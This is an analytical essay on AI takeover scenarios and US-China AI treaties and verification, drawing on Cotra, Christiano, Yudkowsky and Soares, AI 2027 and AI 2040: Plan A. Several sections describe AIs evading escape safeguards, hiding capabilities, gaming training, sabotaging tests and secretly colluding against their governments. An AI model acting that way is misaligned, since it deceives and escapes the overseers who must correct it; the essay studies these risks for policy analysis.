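In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a similar story about a company called Galvanic and its model, Sable. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the main steps. Sable works on mathematics problems for sixteen hours, using 200,000 chips. Galvanic has half a dozen safeguards against escape, all of which worked on earlier models. But Sable reasons in lists of numbers instead of words, and its thinking changes so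 much that the safeguard meant to raise an alarm fails to do so. Sable then solves a few problems in a way that steers its own next round of training. It holds back a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which would attract attention.

None of these steps requires a competitor. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they included only one AI as smart as Sable partly because they find that realistic. They explain in *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?* that they made the company fairly careful so that readers wouldn't attribute the disaster to cynicism about AI companies. Rivalry does come into their wider argument. They expect the most reckless real companies to be much less careful than Galvanic, and if three companies refuse to build a superintelligence but a fourth goes ahead, it still gets built.

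When a takeover comes without warning, a race can only make the danger worse, by leaving less time to invent a test that would have caught the AI.

Real AIs have been less discreet than those Bostrom describes. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were far from able to take over, and people noticed the break-in. The incident makes a takeover with no earlier signs of trouble less likely, though later models may be better at hiding their aims. It also makes it more important to know what developers do after they catch an AI misbehaving.

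### Fixes that hide the fault

A developer that sees signs of danger in its model and sincerely tries to address them can end up making the danger harder to detect. Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) describes how this could happen at a single company, Magma, with a single model, Alex.

Magma trains Alex on many kinds of tasks and rewards it when people rate the results highly. People make mistakes, so they sometimes rate a false answer above a true one. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, for example, Alex would have got higher ratings by hiding any discovery that the Earth goes round the Sun. Alex learns to do whatever gets the best rating, including looking safe. Cotra calls this "playing the training game".

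When Magma catches Alex lying, it penalizes the lie and trains Alex on similar cases until the lying stops. This works well for everyday faults, but Alex may have learned only to avoid lies that Magma can detect. If Magma caught Alex trying to seize control and penalized that too, it would probably make Alex more patient. Alex would pass Magma's tests whether the training had fixed the problem or only taught it to avoid getting caught.

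Magma then puts a huge number of copies of Alex to work on research. The research soon advances so fast that Magma's staff understand little of it, so they can reward Alex only for crude signs of success, such as rising profits. Eventually, Alex can get the most reward by taking control of whatever determines its rewards and defending it against people. Cotra thinks Alex would also want to take over if it had come to care about something other than reward, because people would otherwise keep the power to change Alex.

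One of Cotra's three main assumptions, "racing forward", is that companies keep training more powerful models and don't pause before those models could defeat humanity. It doesn't require a race with China. The other two assumptions are that this kind of training keeps working as models grow, and that companies take only basic precautions against a takeover. Cotra adopted "racing forward" as a starting point for analysis, not as a forecast. Cotra mentions a rival only when explaining why the assumption might come true: someone, "perhaps an authoritarian government", would try to build such an AI, and everyone else would feel pressure to get there first.

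The takeover requires Magma to keep developing Alex until Alex becomes dangerous, but it doesn't require Magma to hurry. If Magma took twice as long but used the same methods, the takeover would probably still happen, because people would still reward some lies. The extra time would help only if Magma doubted its fixes enough to look for better methods, and it has little reason to doubt them when Alex passes its tests.

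The argument's weakest point is its claim that training would find the strategy that earns the most reward. Some researchers told Cotra that training might favor honesty because it is simpler, even if deception earned slightly more reward. Cotra wasn't persuaded, but described experiments that would help test this idea. For example, researchers would reward a model for approaching red objects and correctly predict that it would approach purple ones instead. Many correct predictions like this would show that people can tell in advance when training won't produce the behavior it rewards.

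Passing safety tests can't show that a model is safe, because an honest model and one that hides its goals until it can act on them would both pass. Even a company without rivals could therefore mistakenly believe for years that its model was safe.

### Handing over the work

In other scenarios, people give up control a little at a time because AI does the work better or more cheaply. These are borderline cases of takeover because people agree to most of the steps, but AI can end up with lasting control that nobody wanted it to have.

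Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a scenario he calls "going out with a whimper". It starts from the fact that goals are easier to pursue when people can measure them. A police force, for example, can count reported crimes more easily than actual ones. If AI gets very good at reducing the count, it may eventually do so by hiding failures and suppressing complaints. Investors may own ever more profitable companies while their advisers mislead them about what their money achieves. People correct such problems at first, but the systems eventually become too complicated for them to fix.

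He also describes a sudden catastrophe. Some AIs may come to seek influence, and training would not weed them out, because doing well in training is a good way to gain influence. They make themselves useful until a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack causes many automated systems to fail at once, and people can't recover. If people fix every small failure quickly, they may never see a medium-sized one that would frighten them into acting.

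Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose control even if no AI sought power and each one followed its instructions. They reason that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. About 60% of American GDP goes to labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI does the work and generates the tax revenue, a government can neglect its citizens, as some governments that live on oil revenue already do. Critch's network of automated companies is a similar idea, which Kulveit and colleagues extend to culture and the state.

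One institution might not rescue another. For example, the state could tax AI companies and give the money to people who have lost their jobs. That would solve the immediate problem, but it would leave people dependent on a government that no longer needs them.

Reversing the change would become harder over time. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined people delegating work to 100 billion AIs. By then, he said, almost everyone doing anything in the world would be an AI that didn't want to go back.

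Both accounts involve competition, but mostly not a race that ends when the first to finish takes a prize. In an ordinary market, a shop that insists on human staff loses customers to a cheaper shop year after year, whoever automated first. Rivalry between countries is only part of the pressure. Christiano expects that countries that slowed down would "rapidly fall behind economically and militarily". Kulveit and colleagues list three reasons for governments to adopt AI: geopolitical competition, efficiency and tighter control. The last two would still apply to an American government if China were not a competitor.

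The argument becomes much weaker if market competition disappears as well. Kulveit and colleagues write that people who resist the pressure to automate "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". Nobody would displace a monopolist that kept its human managers. The monopolist might still replace them to save money, and lonely people might still prefer an endlessly patient AI to a friend. But nothing would force either choice, and people would have more time to reverse it. Gradual disempowerment can therefore happen without a foreign rival, but it probably requires some competition.

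*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. The criticism is fair, because someone has to keep paying for better AI. Ordinary customers could fund that progress without a race, but it would probably be slower, which would give voters and courts more time to respond.

### A leader with nobody to beat

Someone with no rivals might also believe a warning and continue anyway, for money, fame or the good the AI could do. Some of the scientists at Los Alamos stayed after the German threat had ended because they wanted to see whether the theory worked.

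CFG's *The future of AI*, the online version of the scenarios by Özcan and colleagues, includes a company that presses on in this way. In the *Plateau* scenario, talk of an arms race has largely faded by the end of 2026 because policymakers no longer expect AI to bring a decisive military edge. Investment is drying up, and competitors have turned to selling products. The leading company, FrontierAI, still bets on a training run five times larger than any before it. In one ending, the bet succeeds. The harm that follows comes from criminals using another company's model, so this isn't a takeover, but it shows that a leader can take a large gamble with no competitor close behind.

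Ambition explains why someone would build a dangerous AI, but it explains less well why they wouldn't test it first. If nobody else can build it before them, they can spend a year on tests and still get the fame and profits. A founder whose investors are losing patience or a President near the end of a term might still be unwilling to wait.

The hope of curing diseases is a more serious reason to hurry, because people die during a pause. To use invented numbers, if the AI would save ten million lives a year, a six-month pause would mean five million deaths that it could have prevented. But in a world of eight billion people, a pause that cut the chance of everyone dying by a tenth of a percentage point would save eight million lives on average. Someone who wanted to save as many lives as possible should therefore pause unless the pause would hardly reduce the risk.

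Ambition probably does more harm by affecting what people believe. Cotra points out that a model that plays the training game could help eliminate diseases and reduce carbon emissions long before it was able to take over. People who saw those benefits would want to read unclear evidence as good news. A leader in that position wouldn't feel reckless, and might honestly believe the fixes had worked.

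### Whether more time would help

If a company without rivals can fail in these ways, ending the race might only postpone a takeover. Whether it would prevent one depends mainly on how long it takes to learn to align a superintelligence.

Suppose a dangerous AI arrives in one year with a race and in four years without one. Suppose also that researchers need six months to solve alignment if it is easy, three years if it is moderately hard and 30 years if it is very hard. All these numbers are invented, and the table is based on the assumption that developers use the time for safety work.

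| Difficulty of alignment | With a race | Without a race |
|---|---|---|
| Easy: six months | People keep control, though war is still possible | People keep control |
| Moderate: three years | AI takeover | People keep control |
| Hard: 30 years | AI takeover, whoever wins | AI takeover three years later, unless developers stop |

Ending the race prevents a takeover only in the middle row. If each level of difficulty is equally likely, ending the race cuts the chance of a takeover from two-thirds to one-third. If "hard" has an 80% chance and the other levels have 10% each, ending the race cuts the chance of a takeover only from 90% to 80%.

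Yudkowsky and Soares expect something like the bottom row. According to *Book Review*, they claim that everyone dies if anyone builds a superintelligence under present conditions with anything close to current techniques. It doesn't matter who builds it or how many competitors they have. In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, they accept that a later start might help if people use the extra years to change direction.

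Others give more weight to the middle row. In a discussion of *The Problem*, an essay from Yudkowsky and Soares's research institute, a commenter judged a takeover about three times less likely if three years separated nearly human-level AI from obvious superintelligence. Cotra thinks avoiding a takeover probably takes more than the basic precautions, but doesn't claim that it is "inherently extremely difficult". If these views are right, Rendall and colleagues have good reason to worry that racing encourages governments and companies to neglect safety.

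Nobody knows which row is correct, and the two sides partly disagree about what developers would do with the time. Many companies plan to have their AIs do much of the safety research once those AIs are good enough. According to the introduction to a podcast interview with Cotra, recorded in October 2025, none had committed to a particular share of AI labor for this, and competitive pressure could be too strong to resist at the crucial moment. Ending the race would remove much of that pressure, but a company could still spend the extra three years making its AI more capable. Kulveit and colleagues think even successful alignment might not be enough, because people could lose influence to AIs that do exactly what their designers intended.

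Ending the race could still be valuable if alignment is very hard, because stopping AI development would be easier. A company without rivals could wait 30 years if it understood that it had to, while a company with a rival a few months behind would have an obvious reason not to. If several companies or countries could build the same AI, they would all have to wait.

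## Treaties and settlements between the United States and China

If the United States and China both stopped at once, neither would have to fear that the other was catching up. Both endings of *AI 2027* include a treaty between the two countries, but only after each has built a superhuman AI, and the AIs work out the terms.

### The pause that China offers

In the race ending, OpenBrain's leaders and the President turn down China's offer of a joint pause in November 2027 because America is winning. China's leader makes the offer because he realizes that the United States could soon use its AI to overthrow his government, and because Chinese safety researchers have frightened him with evidence of misalignment. Most Americans favor negotiating, according to the AI Futures Project.

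China's treaty offer undercuts the main argument against a slowdown from October, because DeepCent would pause too. Opponents of a slowdown had dismissed a last-minute treaty as unlikely, but a month later China is proposing one. OpenBrain's leaders have gone from fearing they will lose to hoping they will win, which gives them a reason to refuse any deal that lets China keep up.

The President could reasonably have doubted that China would keep its word. But nobody in the scene raises this objection or asks for inspections, which would have been an easy way to test whether the offer was sincere.

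A country that is ahead has less reason to want a pause than one that is behind, but in the slowdown ending the United States and China fail to reach a deal even when they are level, in December 2027. Diplomats consider a full pause, a joint research project and an international regulator, but the governments choose none of these. Neither wants to look as if it is giving in, and neither is convinced that technical checks can guarantee the other's honesty. The United States also has a reason to wait, because it can expect its much greater computing power to restore its lead.

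### Two versions of Consensus-1

In the race ending, the two countries agree in 2029 to end their military build-up. Their AIs propose the central term, which is to replace both AIs with a joint successor called Consensus-1. Its goal is supposed to be for America, China and everyone else to flourish. The AIs design Consensus-1 and its hardware together, and each country replaces its old chips under international monitoring.

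The swap goes as promised, but the treaty is a sham because Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart are both misaligned, and Consensus-1's goals are a compromise between theirs. The two AIs made the deal to avoid fighting each other. The treaty leaves the world with a single AI that serves neither country and has no rival to restrain it.

In the slowdown ending, America's Safer-4 is aligned and China's DeepCent-2 is not. At a summit in June 2028, American diplomats warn Chinese diplomats that DeepCent-2 is dangerous and offer to prove it if they can examine the model's weights. The Chinese suspect a trick and refuse, but they agree to run tests designed by Safer-4, using older Chinese models in their own data centers. DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans suggest that it may have sabotaged the tests, but the two sides don't discuss it further.

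A month later, DeepCent-2 secretly approaches Safer-4 and admits that it doesn't care about China. It wants computing power and resources so that it can pursue research tasks forever. The two AIs agree that Safer-4 will get most of the resources in space, because it and the United States are stronger, and DeepCent-2 will get the rest. In exchange for a few percent more of those resources, DeepCent-2 will let Safer-4 replace the Chinese government with an American puppet state.

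Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 also write a public treaty that appears to give both countries nearly everything they want. Consensus-1 will enforce both the treaty and the secret bargain. Safer-4 reports all of this to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the public treaty. The two AIs therefore spend years planning the coup that overthrows China's leaders around 2030.

The AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario with several competing AIs also ends with a public treaty that hides a bargain between AIs.

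### Whom the negotiator serves

Governments have always risked betrayal by their own diplomats, but they can usually read a treaty and have other experts check it. A government that lets a superintelligence negotiate may have nobody who can check its work. If both countries' AI negotiators are misaligned, they share an interest in taking power from the people they represent.

The inspectors in the race ending can confirm that a data center is running Consensus-1, but they can't determine the model's goals. That would require a reliable test of alignment, which OpenBrain also lacked when its researchers wrote the memo about Agent-4.

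The AI Futures Project explains in a note how such a treaty could work if researchers had solved alignment. If they could make a superintelligence follow a company's written principles, they could also make it follow a treaty. The two countries would replace their old AIs gradually and at the same pace. If one of them broke the deal when the replacement was 30% complete, it would have to fight all of its rival's systems and the 30% of its own that already obeyed the treaty. Either country could hide a data center, but most of its own AIs would soon have a duty to find and expose it.

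An AI-brokered treaty addresses distrust between governments because neither has to rely on the other's goodwill, but both have to rely completely on the new AI. The treaty is sound only if alignment is already solved, and the committee in *AI 2027* needs a treaty in October 2027 because alignment isn't solved. Such a treaty could still prevent a war between two countries that each have an aligned AI, but it doesn't help a country that suspects its own AI is misaligned.

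In the slowdown ending, the treaty works for Americans because their AI is honest with them. China's leaders are correctly warned that their own AI is dishonest, but the warning comes from a rival with an obvious motive to lie. In the race ending, China's leader believes a similar warning when it comes from Chinese researchers. This suggests that each government should have its own experts who can test AI models, and that the two governments should agree on the tests before either country depends on its AI. Chinese officials who read the slowdown ending would also have good reason to reject any treaty that an American AI had helped to write.

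### Checking a pause

Verification is how each party to an agreement checks that the other is keeping it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists things governments might want to check, including the properties of a training run, the results of safety tests, the computing power in use and what people do with a finished model. The diplomats in *AI 2027* consider four methods of verification.

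| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agencies | Spies, hackers and satellites look for large training runs | The other country may hide a well-guarded data center |
| Switched-off chips | Inspectors confirm that the chips are off | Both countries lose a great deal of useful computing |
| Monitoring built into hardware | A sealed device beside each chip reports what the chip is doing | The owner may tamper with the device |
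| AI lie detectors | Officials answer questions about whether they are cheating | The technology doesn't work yet, and politicians don't want it |

Switching chips off is the easiest method to verify, but it would be enormously costly because the same chips also run ordinary AI services. Monitoring devices would let those services continue, but each country would want to help design the devices, watch the other install them and send inspectors back regularly.

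All of these methods would probably miss some hidden chips. These would matter less in a short pause, because AI research needs so much computing power. The AI Futures Project estimates that a hidden cluster with 5% of a country's former computing power would allow research at roughly 5% of the former speed. DeepCent would need about five years to catch up if it were three months behind and cheated on that scale while OpenBrain complied. In a longer pause, the advantage would go to whichever country was better at smuggling and spying.

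The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, has published a design for verifying AI computation without chips that both countries trust. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes devices that tap a data center's network and record what passes through it. Separate hardware can then repeat some of the recorded work and check that the results match. This avoids inspecting the inside of every chip, but guards and inspectors still have to make sure that nobody has miswired or bypassed the taps.

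Governments would find it hard to let foreign inspectors near their weapons. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* describes workable ways to verify some AI agreements, but says that detailed rules for mobile devices in areas such as weapons face severe political challenges. A treaty might therefore stop both countries from training a more powerful AI but do little to keep existing AIs out of their drones.

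### *AI 2040: Plan A*

The AI Futures Project released *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. In this scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and contributed some of the new scenario's text, explains how each country could check on the other:

1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips. Only a few companies can design or make advanced AI chips, and all of them are in the United States, China or countries that depend on one of the two. They may sell only to licensed customers, and inspectors check that they comply.
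2. The two countries locate the existing chips. Most are in data centers too large to hide, and sales records help to trace the rest. The scenario estimates that this would find 98.5% of them.
3. The chips go to licensed data centers called whitesites, where the other country's auditors can check the monitoring equipment. The equipment would take one or two years to get ready.

Companies then keep building better AI, but only up to a limit that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s, they pause at AIs about as capable as the best human experts, and people use these AIs to work on alignment. The whitesites' outside connections are so slow that an AI would need decades to copy its weights out over the network, and AIs from other companies and countries watch everything it does.

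Around 2040, once people are very sure that their AIs are aligned, they give the AIs the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, while human governments continue to set policy. The AIs' role resembles that of Consensus-1, but people spend years checking them before handing anything over.

Kokotajlo added two principles in his interview with Rodriguez. Companies would publish how they train their models, so that outsiders could spot unsafe methods and other developers could catch up. The countries would also arrange that, if the deal collapsed, they would destroy the data centers built since it began, because otherwise the race would resume with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much computing power. That arrangement would need its own enforcement, since a country about to start racing would want to keep its newest data centers.

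According to Rodriguez and Cox, the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and the equipment might add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data center. These costs are small compared with what companies spend on AI, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

### Why the plan has a deadline

A longer delay would leave more time to solve alignment, but Alexander gives several reasons not to wait forever. Arms-control deals eventually fail. The START nuclear treaties lasted a few decades, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely two years. Better chips and algorithms may also make it possible to train a dangerous AI on equipment small enough to hide anywhere. Meanwhile, a secret project could use the missing 1.5% of chips.

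MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would delay superintelligence until people could develop it safely, however long that took. A coalition led by the United States and China would track AI chips and limit how much computation developers could use to train a model. The limits are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

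A limit on computation is easier to check than a limit on ability, because inspectors can count chips and hours but may disagree about how capable a model is. However, a computation limit gets weaker as algorithms improve. If a better algorithm needed only a tenth of the computation, developers could stay within the limit and build a model that would previously have required ten times the allowed amount. The coalition would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research too.

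The choice between the two plans depends largely on how hard alignment is. If human-level AIs can solve it in a few years, Plan A brings large benefits sooner and doesn't require a treaty to last for generations. If the problem takes much longer, or if those AIs can escape or deceive the people supervising them, MIRI's plan is safer. Rodriguez and Cox say Plan A allows the pause to continue if nobody has solved alignment, but by then both countries would have many more powerful AIs and a stronger temptation to continue development.

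### The authors' odds

The AI Futures Project doesn't expect governments to adopt its plan, Plan A. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that individual authors give it a 3–15% chance. Rodriguez and Cox give a range of 5–20% for Plan A "or something like it", and this looser description may explain some of the difference.

Friedman also cites the scenario's estimate that the agreement would have a roughly 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Combined with the 3–15% chance of adoption, this implies about a 2–8% chance that the two countries adopt the plan and keep it in good working order for a decade.

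Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even with Plan A in place, but he thinks AIs are more likely than not to turn on people under current conditions. If he is right, the plan would be worth pursuing even though it is unlikely to happen, as long as the attempt didn't take effort away from something more likely to happen.

Friedman objects that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy requires. This is a fair criticism of the American half of the story. As Alexander explains, the writers chose to have the United States make only good decisions, while other countries behave realistically and try to thwart the United States when that suits them. The scenario can therefore help show whether China would accept a deal and whether the checks would work, but it is little help in predicting whether an American President would propose one.

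### If China signs and cheats

A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China would gain by signing Plan A and running a secret project, because the deal would slow the United States whether or not the project succeeded. The reader restated the plan as the United States giving up part of its lead in exchange for several years of alignment research, knowing that China will cheat a little and eventually leave the deal.

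That is a reasonable description, but the trade could still be a good one. According to a reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a secret project would be limited to about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal. It would also struggle to use the best legal AIs for its research, because monitors would watch how people used them. At a thirtieth of the speed, a year's research would take 30 years. Alexander reports a shorter estimate, in which such a project could reach an intelligence explosion in somewhat more than a decade, presumably because chips and published algorithms would improve in the meantime.

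These estimates depend on finding nearly all the chips, and outsiders can't yet count them that precisely. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median is about 3% of the world's AI computing power and, on Epoch AI's figures, roughly a third of China's. The low and high estimates differ by about 6% of the world's total, far more than the 1.5% that Plan A expects to miss.

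Smuggled chips may not be hard to find, since many could be in large data centers. Plan A's inspectors would also have years to work and access to company records, whereas Epoch AI relied largely on indictments and news reports. But inspectors can't use sales records to trace a chip if the buyer lied about where it was going. The 98.5% figure is therefore better read as a target that requires real cooperation from China than as something the United States could achieve alone.

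The United States could also cheat. China would have the same reasons to worry about a secret American project, and American companies start with far more chips.

### Terms that both capitals could accept

Alexander thinks China would have good reasons to accept Plan A. China shares the fear that AI is moving too fast, and it is losing the race, so it would benefit from an enforced tie. American senators could use the same argument against the deal, since a tie would require the United States to give up its lead.

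Supporters of a deal can reply, as Kokotajlo told Rodriguez, that nuclear weapons seldom endanger the country that owns them and can't make a President into a dictator, whereas superintelligence could do both. An American who accepts this has a selfish reason to want a deal even while America is winning. OpenBrain's leaders in the race ending don't accept it, so they see only what they would lose by stopping.

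The rule on publishing research may be the part of Plan A that Washington finds hardest to accept. In 2026 American agencies were accusing Chinese companies of copying American models, and a House committee backed sanctions in response. Plan A would have American companies publish their training methods for everyone, including those Chinese companies. It would also let Chinese auditors into American data centers. Beijing guards information tightly and might find American auditors just as hard to accept.

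A formal treaty would need two-thirds of the Senate. A President could make a less formal agreement without the Senate, as Barack Obama did with Iran, but the next President could withdraw from it. China would therefore have reason to doubt that an American promise would last until 2040.

A smaller first step might be easier. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* includes a version that builds up in stages from current policy. Kokotajlo now thinks that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. According to Rodriguez and Cox, he argues that Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. If he is right, the United States could start without giving up much of its lead. But China might benefit from the American slowdown and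 still refuse to regulate its own companies.

One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that politicians would get that far, arguing that the plan assumes leaders see AI and China as a single problem, while most treat them as separate. But Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had already begun to discuss the two issues together by the time the comment appeared.

### The summits of 2026

Trump and Xi first discussed AI guardrails when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Nobody signed anything, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

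Trump and Xi met again in Washington in September. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi called for keeping AI under human control while Trump resisted restrictions. The two governments were closer in private. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reported that their officials had just held a dialogue on AI even as Trump publicly rejected guardrails. The leaders then agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

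The leaders of the United States and China met in Shenzhen on November 19, their third summit of the year. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with strong interest but had not discussed how to define it. Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China.

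On the same day, Trump told other Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). This doesn't necessarily contradict the agreement with Xi. Plan A, for instance, has no global regulator, and each country regulates its own companies while the others check that it does. But Trump objected that global rules could constrain AI, and any agreement strong enough to stop a model like Agent-4 would have to constrain AI.

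There appears to be no public sign that the summits produced a limit on training, a count of chips or a right to inspect data centers. But the two leaders have a channel of communication, which their counterparts in *AI 2027* lack in August 2027, when Chinese overtures to American diplomats "lead nowhere". The channel could be useful even without a treaty. If an American company found evidence like the memo about Agent-4, officials could use the channel to warn China and propose a pause, though China would still have to decide whether to believe them.

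Both countries would need verification equipment before the emergency to make a pause credible. If preparation takes one or two years, a government that starts after the warning will be too late for a race in which two months seem decisive. IFP, an American think tank, has proposed that CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, help lead a consortium with industry that would develop this technology and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data center. The United States could do this without China's agreement, and it would lose none of its lead if the talks failed.
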